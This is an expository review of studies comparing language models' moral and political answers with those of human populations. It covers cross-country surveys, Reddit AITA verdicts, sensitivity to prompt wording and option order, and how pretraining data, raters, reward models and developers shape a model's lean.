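| Acts | GPT-4o-mini's answers compared with people's |
|---|---|
| Claiming benefits one isn't entitled to, dodging fares, cheating on taxes, taking bribes | Stricter in most countries, with little variation between countries |
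| Homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia, casual sex | Near those of WEIRD countries, whatever the language |
| Death penalty, suicide, prostitution | More permissive than people outside WEIRD countries, mixed within them |
| Political violence | Generally more permissive, and more varied between countries |

(The paper is inconsistent about the second group of acts. One sentence describes the model as more restrictive than people outside WEIRD countries, but the rest of the paper has its answers clustering near those of WEIRD countries, which are the more permissive ones. The sentence looks like a slip.)

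Only the row on sexual and bioethical questions fits the simple explanation that the model holds Western values. On cheating and bribery, the model is stricter than most populations, including Western ones. GPT-4o-mini's near-total condemnation of fare-dodging is further from the views of young Britons, who write much of what appears on forums, than from those of Britons in general, because the young are more tolerant of it. The model is more lenient than people on political violence, which nearly every population condemns.

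Some of these differences matter more than others for value datasets. A model that condemns bribery a little more firmly than people do still gives the same verdict as most of them. But majorities in different countries give opposite answers on homosexuality and divorce, and those are the acts on which the model's answers agree with those of WEIRD countries. GPT-4o-mini is small and fairly old, though, and nobody has yet published the same comparison for current models.

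### Knowing a people's morals without sharing them

A model can answer like an American by default and still know quite well what Egyptians think. Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, tested this kind of knowledge in about 20 models, building on Ramezani and Xu's method. They wrote pairs of sentences such as "In Egypt, divorce is always justifiable" and "In Egypt, divorce is never justifiable", and calculated

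Δ = log *p*(approving sentence) − log *p*(condemning sentence)

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to each sentence. A positive Δ means the model finds the approving sentence more likely. They averaged Δ over five pairs of moral terms, such as "right" and "wrong", and rescaled it to run from −1 to 1. OpenAI's chat models didn't provide the probabilities, so for those the team asked for a number between −1 and 1 directly.

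They then correlated the scores with averages from the World Values Survey and from a 2013 Pew survey. GPT-4o reached 0.50 on the first and 0.62 on the second. Gemma-9, a much smaller model from Google, reached 0.44 and 0.57. Size alone doesn't produce this knowledge. Llama2-70, an older model from Meta that is larger than Gemma-9, got −0.33 and −0.60, so it tended to rate things as more acceptable when people found them less acceptable.

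A correlation of 0.50 may still overstate how well GPT-4o distinguishes between countries, because it pools every combination of country and act. People nearly everywhere think worse of stealing than of divorce, so a model that reflected only this difference would get a positive correlation even if it gave every country the same scores. The survey averages are also flawed, because the team recoded "don't know" and missing answers as 0 on a scale that starts at 1, apparently before averaging. If 10% of a country's people decline to answer and the rest average 5, the average drops to 4.5, and the country looks stricter than it is.

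A companion paper, *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025), compared how much moral scores vary between countries in surveys and in five small, older models. The variance was 0.075 in the World Values Survey and between 0.004 and 0.021 in the models, so the models greatly understated the differences between countries. Larger, more recent models presumably do better, but perhaps not equally for every country. Atari told MacAndrew that in his group's current research, models get the moral values of the United States, Belgium and Germany mostly right and those of Egypt and Turkey systematically wrong.

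These studies measure two kinds of resemblance. Wightman and colleagues don't name a country in their prompts, so they measure models' default answers, while Mohammadi and colleagues name one and measure models' knowledge of its morality. A model that did badly for Egypt on the first test but well on the second would have learned about Egyptian morality but would not use that knowledge unless the prompt named Egypt.

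### A test on Social Chemistry's rules

Opinion surveys don't closely resemble the everyday quarrels in value datasets. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test on a value dataset itself. It uses 400 rules of thumb from Social Chemistry 101, drawn equally from r/confessions, AITA, ROCStories and Dear Abby. One is "You should always help out your family with money." Forbes and colleagues, who created the dataset, had 50 annotators, rather than the usual one, guess how many people would agree with each of these rules. In all, 100 annotators took part, and Forbes and colleagues supplied their age, income and other details.

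Galarnyk and colleagues gave the same task to 11 models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and three sizes of Llama 3.1. Each model estimated what share of people would agree with a rule by choosing one of five bands, from under 1% to over 90%. The team then counted how many bands separated the model's answer from the most common answer in each group of annotators. The distance ranges from 0, a perfect match, to 4, and they scored a refusal to answer as 4.

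They then looked for the group with the smallest average distance from each model:

| Trait | Closest group for most models | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 18–29 (9 of 11 models) | 30–39 (2) |
| Income | $75,000–$100,000 (8) | Under $30,000 (3) |
| Education | Bachelor's degree (9) | No bachelor's degree (2) |
| Marital status | Never married (11) | None |
| Children | None (11) | None |
| Sex | Female (6) | Male (5) |

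Galarnyk and colleagues conclude that models most resemble younger and wealthier adults, but the evidence is better for age than for income. If models matched people better the more they earned, the 11 annotators with incomes of $100,000 or more should have been the closest match for at least one model. They were not the closest match for any, and three models were closest to the lowest income bracket. The results on marriage and children may not add much either, because young people are less likely to be married or have children, so these results could partly reflect the same young annotators.

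The groups are also very small. Fifteen of the 100 annotators were in the $75,000–$100,000 bracket, and half of the 100 rated any given rule, so only about seven or eight people in that bracket rated each one. With five answer bands, one person can easily change the most common answer in a group that size. Across all annotators, agreement about how many people would accept a rule was no better than chance. If the income group's answers happened to fall near the ones that models tend to give, several models would match that group for the same reason, so the match in eight of 11 models should not be counted as eight independent results.

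The comparison is also complicated because the models and the annotators were estimating what other people think, not giving their own judgments. A 25-year-old and a chatbot might both put support for "It's good to work at home" at 75–90%, even if they would judge the statement differently themselves. Small changes in the prompt also changed some models' answers a great deal. Adding a short description to each band increased the smallest Llama model's average distance from the annotators on r/confessions rules from 0.77 to 2.56.

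All 100 annotators lived in the United States and 83 were white, so the test can't show whether the models are closer to Americans than to anyone else, and it provides little evidence about race. It does give some support to the idea that older models fit younger Americans better on everyday norms. Wightman and colleagues did not find the same for Europe, where the youngest respondents were among the worst matched on average.

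### What a resemblance proves about training data

These results don't show that the populations a model resembles wrote its training text. Uruguay was one of the two countries closest to GPT in *Which Humans?*, but its roughly 3.5 million people can't have written more than a tiny share of the web. When researchers asked English questions of models trained mostly on English text, the models resembled Sweden more than Britain. If the amount of text from each country determined resemblance, Britain should have come out ahead.

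Models probably resemble Swedes and Uruguayans because these populations hold views that are also common among people who write a lot online, or among the people who train the models. Certain opinions tend to occur together, so a model that learns a set of them from one group will resemble every other group that shares that set. A developer could produce the same resemblance by writing principles about equal treatment, without adding any Swedish text to the training data.

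Atari and colleagues reasonably call WEIRD training data the most likely cause of the lean, but their results don't distinguish it from other causes. GPT's similarity to a nation correlated at 0.85 with the nation's score on the United Nations' development index, at 0.85 with income per head, and at 0.69 with the share of people online. If internet access were the main cause, one might expect the last correlation to be the highest. But the three measures are correlated with one another, so the difference is only weak evidence against that explanation.

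Santurkar and colleagues found that the groups closest to OpenAI's post-trained models resembled the workers who, according to an OpenAI paper, had rated an earlier system's answers. Those workers were mostly young and college-educated. The match suggests that raters influenced the models' answers, but the researchers did not draw that conclusion because OpenAI has not published who rated the answers for the models they tested.

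A poor match also doesn't show that a people's writing is missing from the training text. A model can learn what Egyptians think and still give a different answer when the prompt doesn't mention Egypt. The comparisons do show that models' default answers are not a representative sample of humanity, or even of Europe. They also support one prediction of the narrow-public answer, that resemblance should fall with distance from the rich West.

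## Whether the resemblance is stable

Most researchers who compare models with populations ask each question in only one form. If a model's resemblance to Swedes disappears when researchers reword the questions or reorder the options, the resemblance was mostly a product of the test, as the "no population" answer predicts. A model's answer to any one question is unreliable, and models repeat the web crowd's verdicts on everyday quarrels less often than one would expect from a copy. But the lean towards rich Western countries recurs in averages over many questions, which is hard to explain if the resemblance changes at random.

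### Changing the wording and the order

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, gave ten models the Political Compass Test, an online quiz of 62 propositions on subjects such as the economy, religion and sex. The test has no neutral option, and most earlier studies had told models they had to pick an answer. Without that instruction, three of the four GPT models never picked one. Even the most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, didn't pick one for about a quarter of the propositions. In a sample of 100 of these non-answers, the model stressed in 95 that it can't express an opinion, and in 63 it gave arguments for both sides.

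Röttger and colleagues then forced GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B to either agree or disagree with each proposition, and tried ten wordings of the opening question. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Across the ten wordings, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral 7B did so on 14.

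They also asked the two models to write a blog post or similar text taking a clear stance on each proposition. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 propositions when it chose from options but mostly disagreed with them when it wrote freely, and Mistral did the same on 23. No proposition showed the reverse pattern. Random noise would have produced changes in both directions, so offering options seems to produce more agreement than free writing does, whatever the proposition.

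Khan and colleagues compared such effects with real differences between countries. They put 180 survey questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, changing only whether the options ran up or down the scale and whether the model replied with a number or with words. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 15 countries in the survey differed from one another by a standard deviation of 0.114, about a third of a step on a four-option question. Changing the format often moved a model's average answer by more than that, so a model could move from one country's average to another's even when the content of the questions stayed the same.

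Khan and colleagues also showed that forcing a model to choose can produce an apparent preference. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality, based on questions that made it choose between two outcomes. Khan and colleagues found unequal values for 11 countries when they offered four options and no neutral one. When they added "no preference" as a fifth option, GPT-4o chose it for every pair of countries. A forced choice may still reveal a slight preference that a neutral option hides, but it can also make that preference look strong.

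Researchers still find these problems in 2026. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) tested models from four open families, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen, on the World Values Survey and two other opinion tests. The score for each question was the share of prompt versions that produced the model's most common answer, so 1 means the answer never changed. Scores averaged 0.89 when the researchers paraphrased the instruction but only 0.33 when they shuffled the options.

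Shuffling the answer options also lowered the score on factual tests to 0.49, which is suspiciously low. Models like these usually get school science questions right wherever the correct option appears, so part of the drop may come from how the team matched shuffled answers back to the originals. But *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) also reports a large effect of option order. Researchers trained models on different mixtures of opinion text and measured how the models' agreement with survey items changed. In most cases, reversing the options reversed the direction of the change.

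### A steady lean or a different match each time

The strongest evidence against a stable resemblance comes from Boelaert and colleagues' *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?*, which reports that the models' answers barely vary and that the group they most resemble changes at random. The preprint's abstract, reproduced in *Les LLM ont-ils leur propre vision du monde ?* (2024), attributes most of the models' error to the nature of current language models and not just to their training data.

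Münker (2025), in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, found a similar result with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Llama 3.1 8B gave much the same scores whichever country it was answering for, and Mistral 7B's scores were consistently offset from human scores.

A match that changes with the topic doesn't by itself set models apart from people, though. Khan and colleagues sorted 65 countries into groups using only a few of six cultural dimensions, such as individualism. With very few dimensions, the groups matched those based on all six hardly better than chance, whether the answers came from people or models, so a short questionnaire would not reliably place a real country either.

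Qi and colleagues tested whether a model has a WEIRD lean or a pattern that fits no group. They compared GPT-3.5 Instruct's answers to 47 World Values Survey questions with those of people in 64 countries and territories, and rated each place separately on the five WEIRD traits. The model's answers were closer to a country's the higher the country scored on any of the five. When they put all five into one regression, only wealth and being Western still predicted a closer match. Wealth was the stronger predictor (standardised coefficient of −0.47 on the distance, against −0.32), and the result for being Western was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.047). East Asian countries and Russia also matched fairly well when the prompt named the country.

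Qi and colleagues found that the resemblance was uneven and followed wealth more than geography. A resemblance that varied at random shouldn't track national income across 64 places. But the pattern could also come from how models handle multiple-choice questions, and that needs ruling out. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave 43 models questions from the American Community Survey, a US government survey that mostly asks about people's circumstances. The order and labels of the options largely determined the answers, and the models favoured whichever option was labelled "A". When the team randomised the order, the answers spread out almost evenly. If people in rich countries happen to be more divided on Qi and colleagues' 47 questions, a model with no outlook would appear to resemble them.

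Qi and colleagues also tested only one model and did not vary the order of the options. They chose an old model partly because newer ones, such as GPT-4, tended to assign extreme probabilities to their answers, which made those answers hard to compare with human answers. But this lack of variety in a model's answers is half of what Boelaert and colleagues mean by machine bias.

### How a model can lean and still be unreliable

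The two findings are compatible, because a model can have a lean on average and still give erratic answers. Suppose Swedes average 8 and Bulgarians 4 on some ten-point question, and four wordings of it get the answers 10, 4, 9 and 5 from a model. The model's average is 7, much closer to the Swedes. Its typical error splits into two parts:

average squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the group's, and variance is how widely the model's answers scatter around their own average. The model's variance is 6.5 in both comparisons. The error is the squared bias plus the variance, which is 1² + 6.5 = 7.5 for the Swedes and 3² + 6.5 = 15.5 for the Bulgarians, so the model is closer to the Swedes overall. But a researcher who used only the second or fourth wording would report that it resembles Bulgarians.

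The same thing happens across questions. Wightman and colleagues found that recent models' answers were closer to Swedes' than to Bulgarians' by an average of 0.09 on their similarity score. Suppose this gap varies from question to question along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.30, which is a made-up figure. The model would then be closer to Bulgarians on about 38% of questions. But the average over 47 questions has a standard deviation of only

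0.30 / √47 ≈ 0.044

so about 98% of questionnaires of that length would put the Swedes closer. Someone who looked at one question at a time would see the best match keep changing, and someone who looked at the average would see a steady lean. (The real advantage of averaging is smaller, because questions on related topics, such as gay rights and gender equality, tend to err together.)

### How much averaging recovers

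A natural response to the instability findings is to ask each question in many ways and average the answers, and there is decent evidence for this approach. In the Political Compass experiment, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the political map under all ten wordings, although each moved within it by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites Rozado's finding that models' political lean keeps the same direction across different tests.

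Newer models may also be steadier. *AuAu* (2026) tests models such as Gemini 3, Grok 4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 for authoritarian attitudes. Reversing the order of the options hardly changed the average score, and on multiple-choice questions the models' scores in the two orders correlated at 0.93. Single answers may still have changed, since changes in opposite directions cancel out. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), results from a value questionnaire varied by 9.3% across five versions of the prompt, while decisions in concrete scenarios varied by only 2.5%. Some of the instability may therefore come from asking models to describe their own values.

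But averaging only removes errors that differ from one version of a question to the next. According to *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), the value rankings that Mazeika and colleagues found stayed coherent when researchers changed the phrasing and option labels and translated the questions into seven languages. Every version still lacked a neutral option, so more rewording would not have shown what GPT-4o does when it has one. Similarly, more multiple-choice wordings would not have shown that GPT-3.5 disagrees with many of the same propositions when it writes freely.

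*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* reports that a model's measured similarity to people also changes significantly depending on whether the model reasons before answering and whether researchers use its most likely answer or a randomly sampled one.

The reply therefore holds for the broad direction of a lean, provided researchers vary the order and format as well as the wording. It also refutes the strongest version of the "no population" answer, in which the closest group is purely random. It doesn't support claims about single questions, such as what a model thinks of divorce. A person who asks a chatbot about divorce gets one answer to one wording, which may not match the average, just as the model in the ten-point example never gave the average answer of 7.

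### Verdicts on everyday quarrels

Models that had simply absorbed the web crowd's morality should repeat its verdicts on quarrels they haven't seen. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) tested this in *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, using 10,826 AITA posts that, as far as they could tell, were too recent to be in the models' training text. They had seven models each choose one of the forum's five verdicts for each post, then compared those choices with the verdict in the top-voted comment. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and negative for systematic disagreement.

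| Model | Agreement with Reddit | Agreement with itself | Most common verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.34 | 0.85 | NTA (75%) |
| PaLM 2 Bison | 0.21 | 0.65 | NTA (88%) |
| Claude Haiku | 0.17 | 0.89 | NTA (87%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.16 | 0.60 | NTA (55%) |
| Gemma 7B | −0.03 | 0.41 | NTA (61%) |
| Llama 2 7B | −0.29 | 0.37 | YTA (79%) |
| Mistral 7B | −0.52 | 0.71 | NAH (39%) |

Each model's verdicts agree across repeated runs much more than they agree with Reddit's, so the mismatch isn't mainly noise. The models have consistent tendencies, which differ from one model to another. Even GPT-4's score is less impressive than it looks. Its alpha and the share of each verdict imply that it matched the top comment on just under three-quarters of the posts, while a program that always answered NTA would have matched 76%.

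In one post, the narrator refuses to go into a shop and buy emergency contraception for an 18-year-old sister with social anxiety. The top comment blamed the narrator because of what a pregnancy could do to the sister's life. The models gave four different verdicts between them, and most treated the story as being about the sister's anxiety. (Sachdeva and van Nuenen picked this example partly for the range of verdicts, so it isn't typical.)

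In *Human-AI Moral Judgment Congruence on Real-World Scenarios*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2025) found a more consistent difference. Five models that were then state of the art judged 847 AITA posts more leniently than the forum did. PaLM 2 Bison and Claude Haiku fit that pattern, though Llama 2 clearly doesn't. Li and colleagues also found that translating a post changed models' verdicts. Nobody in these studies asked people outside the forum, so a more lenient model may not be further from people in general.

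#### When people disagree

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) compared how people's and models' verdicts were split, rather than which verdict was most common. They took 1,618 AITA dilemmas from the second half of 2024 and had GPT-4o-mini retell each one without the forum's jargon. They asked ten models, including o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, for as many judgements of each dilemma as people had given, about 32 on average. The gap is the difference between the share of people who judged the conduct acceptable and the share of the model's answers that called it acceptable.

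OpenAI's models had an average gap of 0.25. The gap was small where at least 90% of commenters agreed, and it rose to 0.34 where they were almost evenly split, because the models often kept giving the same verdict.

The models' agreement with people falls as people disagree more, but part of this is arithmetic. A program that always gave the majority's verdict would be off by 0.05 when 95% of people agree and by 0.45 when 55% do. Because the dilemmas are spread evenly over the levels of agreement, that program's average gap would also be about 0.25. A coin toss would average 0.25 too, but its largest gaps would be where people agree most. The models evidently pick the forum's side fairly often, but their answers don't reflect how divided the forum is.

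Some of the variety the models do show depends on the temperature setting. In the preprint, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2025) also ran the models at temperature 0, which removes nearly all the randomness from their answers. The gap grew for every model, rising from 0.25 to 0.34 for GPT-4o-mini.

#### Retelling the same story

A follow-up, *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B on 2,939 AITA posts from early 2025, edited without changing the underlying conflict. Small edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts, about what the models' ordinary inconsistency would produce. Retelling the story from another point of view, without the forum's language, altered 24.3%. Some of a model's match with AITA may therefore depend on the post looking like an AITA post.

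How the question was asked mattered most. The researchers tried three set-ups, which differed in where the instructions appeared, whether the explanation came before the verdict, and whether there were any instructions. Only 35.7% of cases got the same verdict in all three. That figure probably exaggerates the problem for typical posts, because the verdict most likely to flip was "nobody is at fault". It made up a quarter of the sample, which contained equal numbers of four verdicts, but only about 2% of top comments in the earlier study. Another model also had to sort the free-form replies into verdicts, a task on which two human annotators agreed only 66% of the time.

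Text unrelated to the quarrel can also affect a model's verdict. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), adding such text with a negative tone shifted GPT-4.1's probability of answering NTA by an average of 12 percentage points, while positive or neutral text shifted it by only two or three.

The newest large models in these AITA studies date from the first half of 2025, and stronger models may well be more consistent. The closest evidence on models from 2026 comes from *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which tested 13 open models, including Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. On dilemmas that speakers of each language had judged, the models scored 0.75 in English and 0.32 in Hindi, where 1 would be a perfect match with the speakers' judgments. Newer open models evidently still have the language problem that Li and colleagues found.

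Pooling different models brings their verdicts closer to the crowd's. In Sachdeva and van Nuenen's study, the more of the seven models chose NTA or YTA, the larger the share of commenters who had chosen the same verdict. Russo and colleagues' panel of models had a gap of 0.22, smaller than any single model's. Part of the improvement is automatic, because models that disagree produce a split, which is closer to a divided crowd than a single verdict is. But that can't explain why support for a verdict among the models rises and falls with support on the forum. The models' shared tendencies resemble the forum more than most of the models do individually, as one would expect if they had learned from much the same web text and then diverged in post-training.

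## Whether the lean comes from the web, the labellers or the developers

Web text gives a model moral associations that later training doesn't fully remove, but the example answers that developers use early in post-training seem to have more effect on which side the model takes. The evidence comes mainly from small open models. Outsiders can't repeat the experiments on commercial chatbots, because companies publish little about their training text or raters and rarely release a model's intermediate versions.

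To trace a lean to one source, a researcher has to vary that source and hold the rest constant.

| Where a lean can enter | What would single it out |
|---|---|
| What the web contains | Add or remove one kind of text and keep the post-training the same |
| Which pages pass the filter | Train two models from the same bulk copy of the web, one with the filter and one without |
| Who rates the answers | Have different groups rate the same answers, then train the same model on each set of ratings |
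| The developer's example answers and written principles | Train the same base model with different examples or principles |

Most studies compare finished models from different companies, which changes everything in the table at once.

### What the web contains

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of experiment in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, using news articles scripted by the Chinese government. They did additional training in Chinese on three copies of Llama 2 13B, a Meta model whose original training data contained little Chinese. One copy was trained on scripted news, another on unscripted state-controlled news with the same topics and dates, and the third on ordinary Chinese web pages. All three then went through the same English-language post-training.

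After the model was trained on only 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's. The other two kinds of text had a similar but weaker effect. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the version trained on scripted news answered no and cited the "people's democracy".

Since the post-training was identical, the added text must have caused the difference. The effect per article is probably smaller in a commercial model, because Llama 2 was trained on these articles all together at the end of its general training. But there are many such articles. Waight and colleagues found long passages of state-coordinated news in 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open collection of web text, or about 41 times as many documents as Chinese Wikipedia contributes. Among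 documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most were copies on other sites. This slightly changes the narrow-public answer, because a group's weight in web text depends on how often other sites copy its words as well as on how many of its members write.

### Which pages pass the filter

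In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the filter that OpenAI used to choose web pages for GPT-3 and had it score 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. They chose school newspapers because they could partly infer the writers' backgrounds from a school's location, which is usually not possible with web pages.

Articles from richer, more urban and better-educated places scored higher. Each factor had a small effect on its own. A doubling of local house prices raised the average score by about one percentage point, as did a 17-point increase in the share of adults with degrees. But the effects add up. Compare a school in a fully urban county, where 60% of local adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000, with one in a fully rural county, where the figures are 20% and $100,000. The published coefficients give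 a gap of

0.069 + 0.4 × 0.059 + 3 × 0.010 ≈ 0.12

or 12 percentage points. (The 3 is the number of doublings from $100,000 to $800,000.) Even so, all the background factors together explain only 14% of the variation between schools.

Subject and style mattered more. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food, and using "I" or "you" lowered a score by 5 points. An AITA post is a first-person story about someone's private life, so a filter like this would tend to give it a lower score, although a long post's length would partly offset this. The filter may therefore have reduced the amount of personal moral storytelling in GPT-3's training text more than it changed who wrote that text.

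Gururangan and colleagues didn't train models on filtered and unfiltered text, so their results don't show whether the filter changed any model's moral answers. The filter also dates from 2020. A more recent paper, *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), reports the share of left- and right-leaning documents in several open training sets.

| Training set | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
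|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | General training | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.5 to 1 |
| RefinedWeb | General training | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 to 1 |
| Dolma 3 | General training | 3.84% | 1.85% | 2.1 to 1 |
| DPO3 | Post-training, preferences between answers | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 to 1 |
| SFT3 | Post-training, example answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 to 1 |

The paper's average ratio of about 3 to 1 obscures a difference between the general collections and the post-training sets. Different teams built the three general collections with different selection rules, yet the ratios were similar, which suggests that the choice of filter has little effect on political balance. The ratio is about twice as high or more in the post-training sets, which developers put together much more deliberately. However, political documents are a small part of all these sets, and a party lean is only a rough guide to views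 on lying or family duty.

### Who rates the answers

People can't rate every answer that a model produces during training, so developers usually train a reward model, a second model that predicts the raters' preferences. It learns from pairs of answers in which a person preferred one to the other. If it gives the two answers scores of *r*₁ and *r*₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

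*e*^*r*₁ / (*e*^*r*₁ + *e*^*r*₂)

With scores of 2 and 1, for example, the higher-scoring answer has a 73% probability of being preferred. The chatbot then learns to produce answers that score highly, so a moral lean in the reward model can pass to the chatbot.

Leading companies say little about who their raters are. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is an exception. OpenAI used about 40 contractors, and 19 of them answered a demographic survey. About three-quarters of the 19 were under 35, and most had degrees. Roughly a fifth were Filipino, a fifth were Bangladeshi, and slightly fewer were American.

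Atari and colleagues found GPT closest to people in the United States and Uruguay. If raters simply passed on their own values, one might expect OpenAI's models to resemble Filipinos and Bangladeshis at least as much as Americans. One likely reason for the mismatch is that raters follow the company's instructions, so their ratings partly record what the company wants. A 2022 survey of 19 people also can't represent today's workforce.

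Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, measured whose opinions reward models favour. The study had seven open reward models, mostly from 2024, score each possible answer to questions from American opinion polls. It converted the scores into percentages and compared these with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. The scores best matched the answers of people from the South and people with less formal education. The order of the groups, from best match to worst, was fairly similar across the seven models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67.

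This is nearly the reverse of what Santurkar and colleagues found for OpenAI's post-trained models, which most resembled liberal, educated and well-off Americans. But the base models in that study most resembled people with lower incomes, and a reward model is normally built from a language model, so it may keep some of that resemblance. Another possible explanation is that a reward model that gives all the options similar scores will best match whichever group is most divided. Elle did not test the companies' own reward models, which could differ a lot from these seven.

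Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, provide better evidence that reward models keep values from the pretrained models they are built on. They studied ten leading open reward models, built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, and recorded how each scored every word in its vocabulary as a one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. One developer had trained a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model on the same ratings. The Llama-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Freedom", and the Gemma-based model to versions of "Love".

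More generally, Llama-based reward models ranked words about individual achievement higher, while Gemma-based ones ranked words about relationships higher. The base models showed this difference before any post-training, so raters can't have created it.

To see whether ratings could remove the difference, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from both families on identical data. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. Roughly 100,000 comparisons were needed to largely remove it. When they added a reward model based on Alibaba's Qwen, it still differed from the other two after 100,000 comparisons.

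The usual reading, that the influence of web text persists after training on labellers' ratings, seems right. But Llama and Gemma both learned from enormous amounts of web text and still came out different. The way Meta and Google selected the text or trained on it must have separated them, so part of what looks like the web's influence is the developers'. Ranking single words is also a different task from judging how someone treated their sister.

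### One model, stage by stage

Comparing the same model before and after post-training avoids having to compare different companies' models. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for seven base models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. The base models already distinguished concerns such as care and loyalty in ways that matched human labels. Post-training strengthened some of these distinctions and weakened others, and the pattern differed between families.

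A model can tell loyalty from fairness without ranking one above the other, so this doesn't settle where its stances come from. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked stances directly in four base models, two from Llama 3 and two from Qwen3, as they went through post-training. At many points in the process, the models answered 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

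The early stage, supervised fine-tuning, trains a model to imitate example answers. Bhatia and colleagues used two popular sets of examples. WildChat contains real conversations between people and chatbots, and Alpaca contains machine-written tasks and answers. Training on WildChat made the smaller Llama model 38 percentage points more likely to give a neutral answer on immigration, and this shift happened in the first tenth of the training. After training on Alpaca, its neutral answers rose by only 1 point and its supportive answers by 15.

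The two versions started from the same base model, so the difference between them came from their training examples. Each version also resembled its examples, since 72% of the relevant WildChat conversations were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca items were supportive. The makers of these datasets were trying to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them political views. WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5, which tended to stay neutral, so the model trained on them learned a tendency that OpenAI had trained into an older model. This makes the result hard to attribute to the views of any public.

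In the later stage, the models learned from preferences between pairs of answers. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that this changed the models' values little or not at all, but their figures don't support so strong a conclusion. On climate change, two of the three training methods raised supportive answers by 20 and 27 points, more than training on Alpaca had raised them on immigration. The changes on abortion were smaller, at 13 points or less.

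The researchers do have a convincing explanation for why training on preferences often changes a model's stances so little. In the standard datasets, the preferred and rejected answers usually take the same stance and differ in length or tone. Raters can pass on a moral view only if they have morally different answers to choose between. To test this, the researchers wrote pairs with opposite stances for 9,453 prompts. When the supportive answer was always the preferred one, direct preference optimisation raised the smaller Llama's support on immigration by 53 points. Another method, which penalises a model for moving away from its starting point, had almost no effect with the same pairs.

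OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, changed in a similar way in *RoleConflictBench* (2025), a test about conflicts between social roles. In scenarios about work, security was the leading value in 55% of the base model's choices, 82% after supervised fine-tuning and 78% in the finished version. Across the models in the test, the values behind their choices also became less varied with more post-training, and most choices reflected benevolence, security or concern for everyone's welfare. If developers train on similar examples, or on examples written by one another's chatbots, that could explain why models from different countries often lean the same way.

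### Where the developer is based

Buyl and colleagues found clear differences between regions without asking models for their opinions outright. They had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. They then showed each description to the same model in a new conversation and asked what the writer probably thought of the person.

One dimension, running from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, accounted for 55% of the variation in the average ratings. Western models gave relatively high ratings to figures associated with equality, human rights and minority groups. American models answering in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human-rights activists more highly than Chinese models answering in Chinese did. The Chinese models mostly gave higher ratings to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

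Models also varied a lot within countries. Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok were at opposite ends of the American range in 2024, with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models closer to Grok and Meta's closer to Gemini. In China, Baidu's model was more favourable to Chinese policies than Alibaba's, perhaps because Baidu was aiming at the domestic market. The regional averages are also hard to compare, because each model answered only in languages it supports, so a region's average partly reflects its mix of languages, and because only two of the models came from Arab countries.

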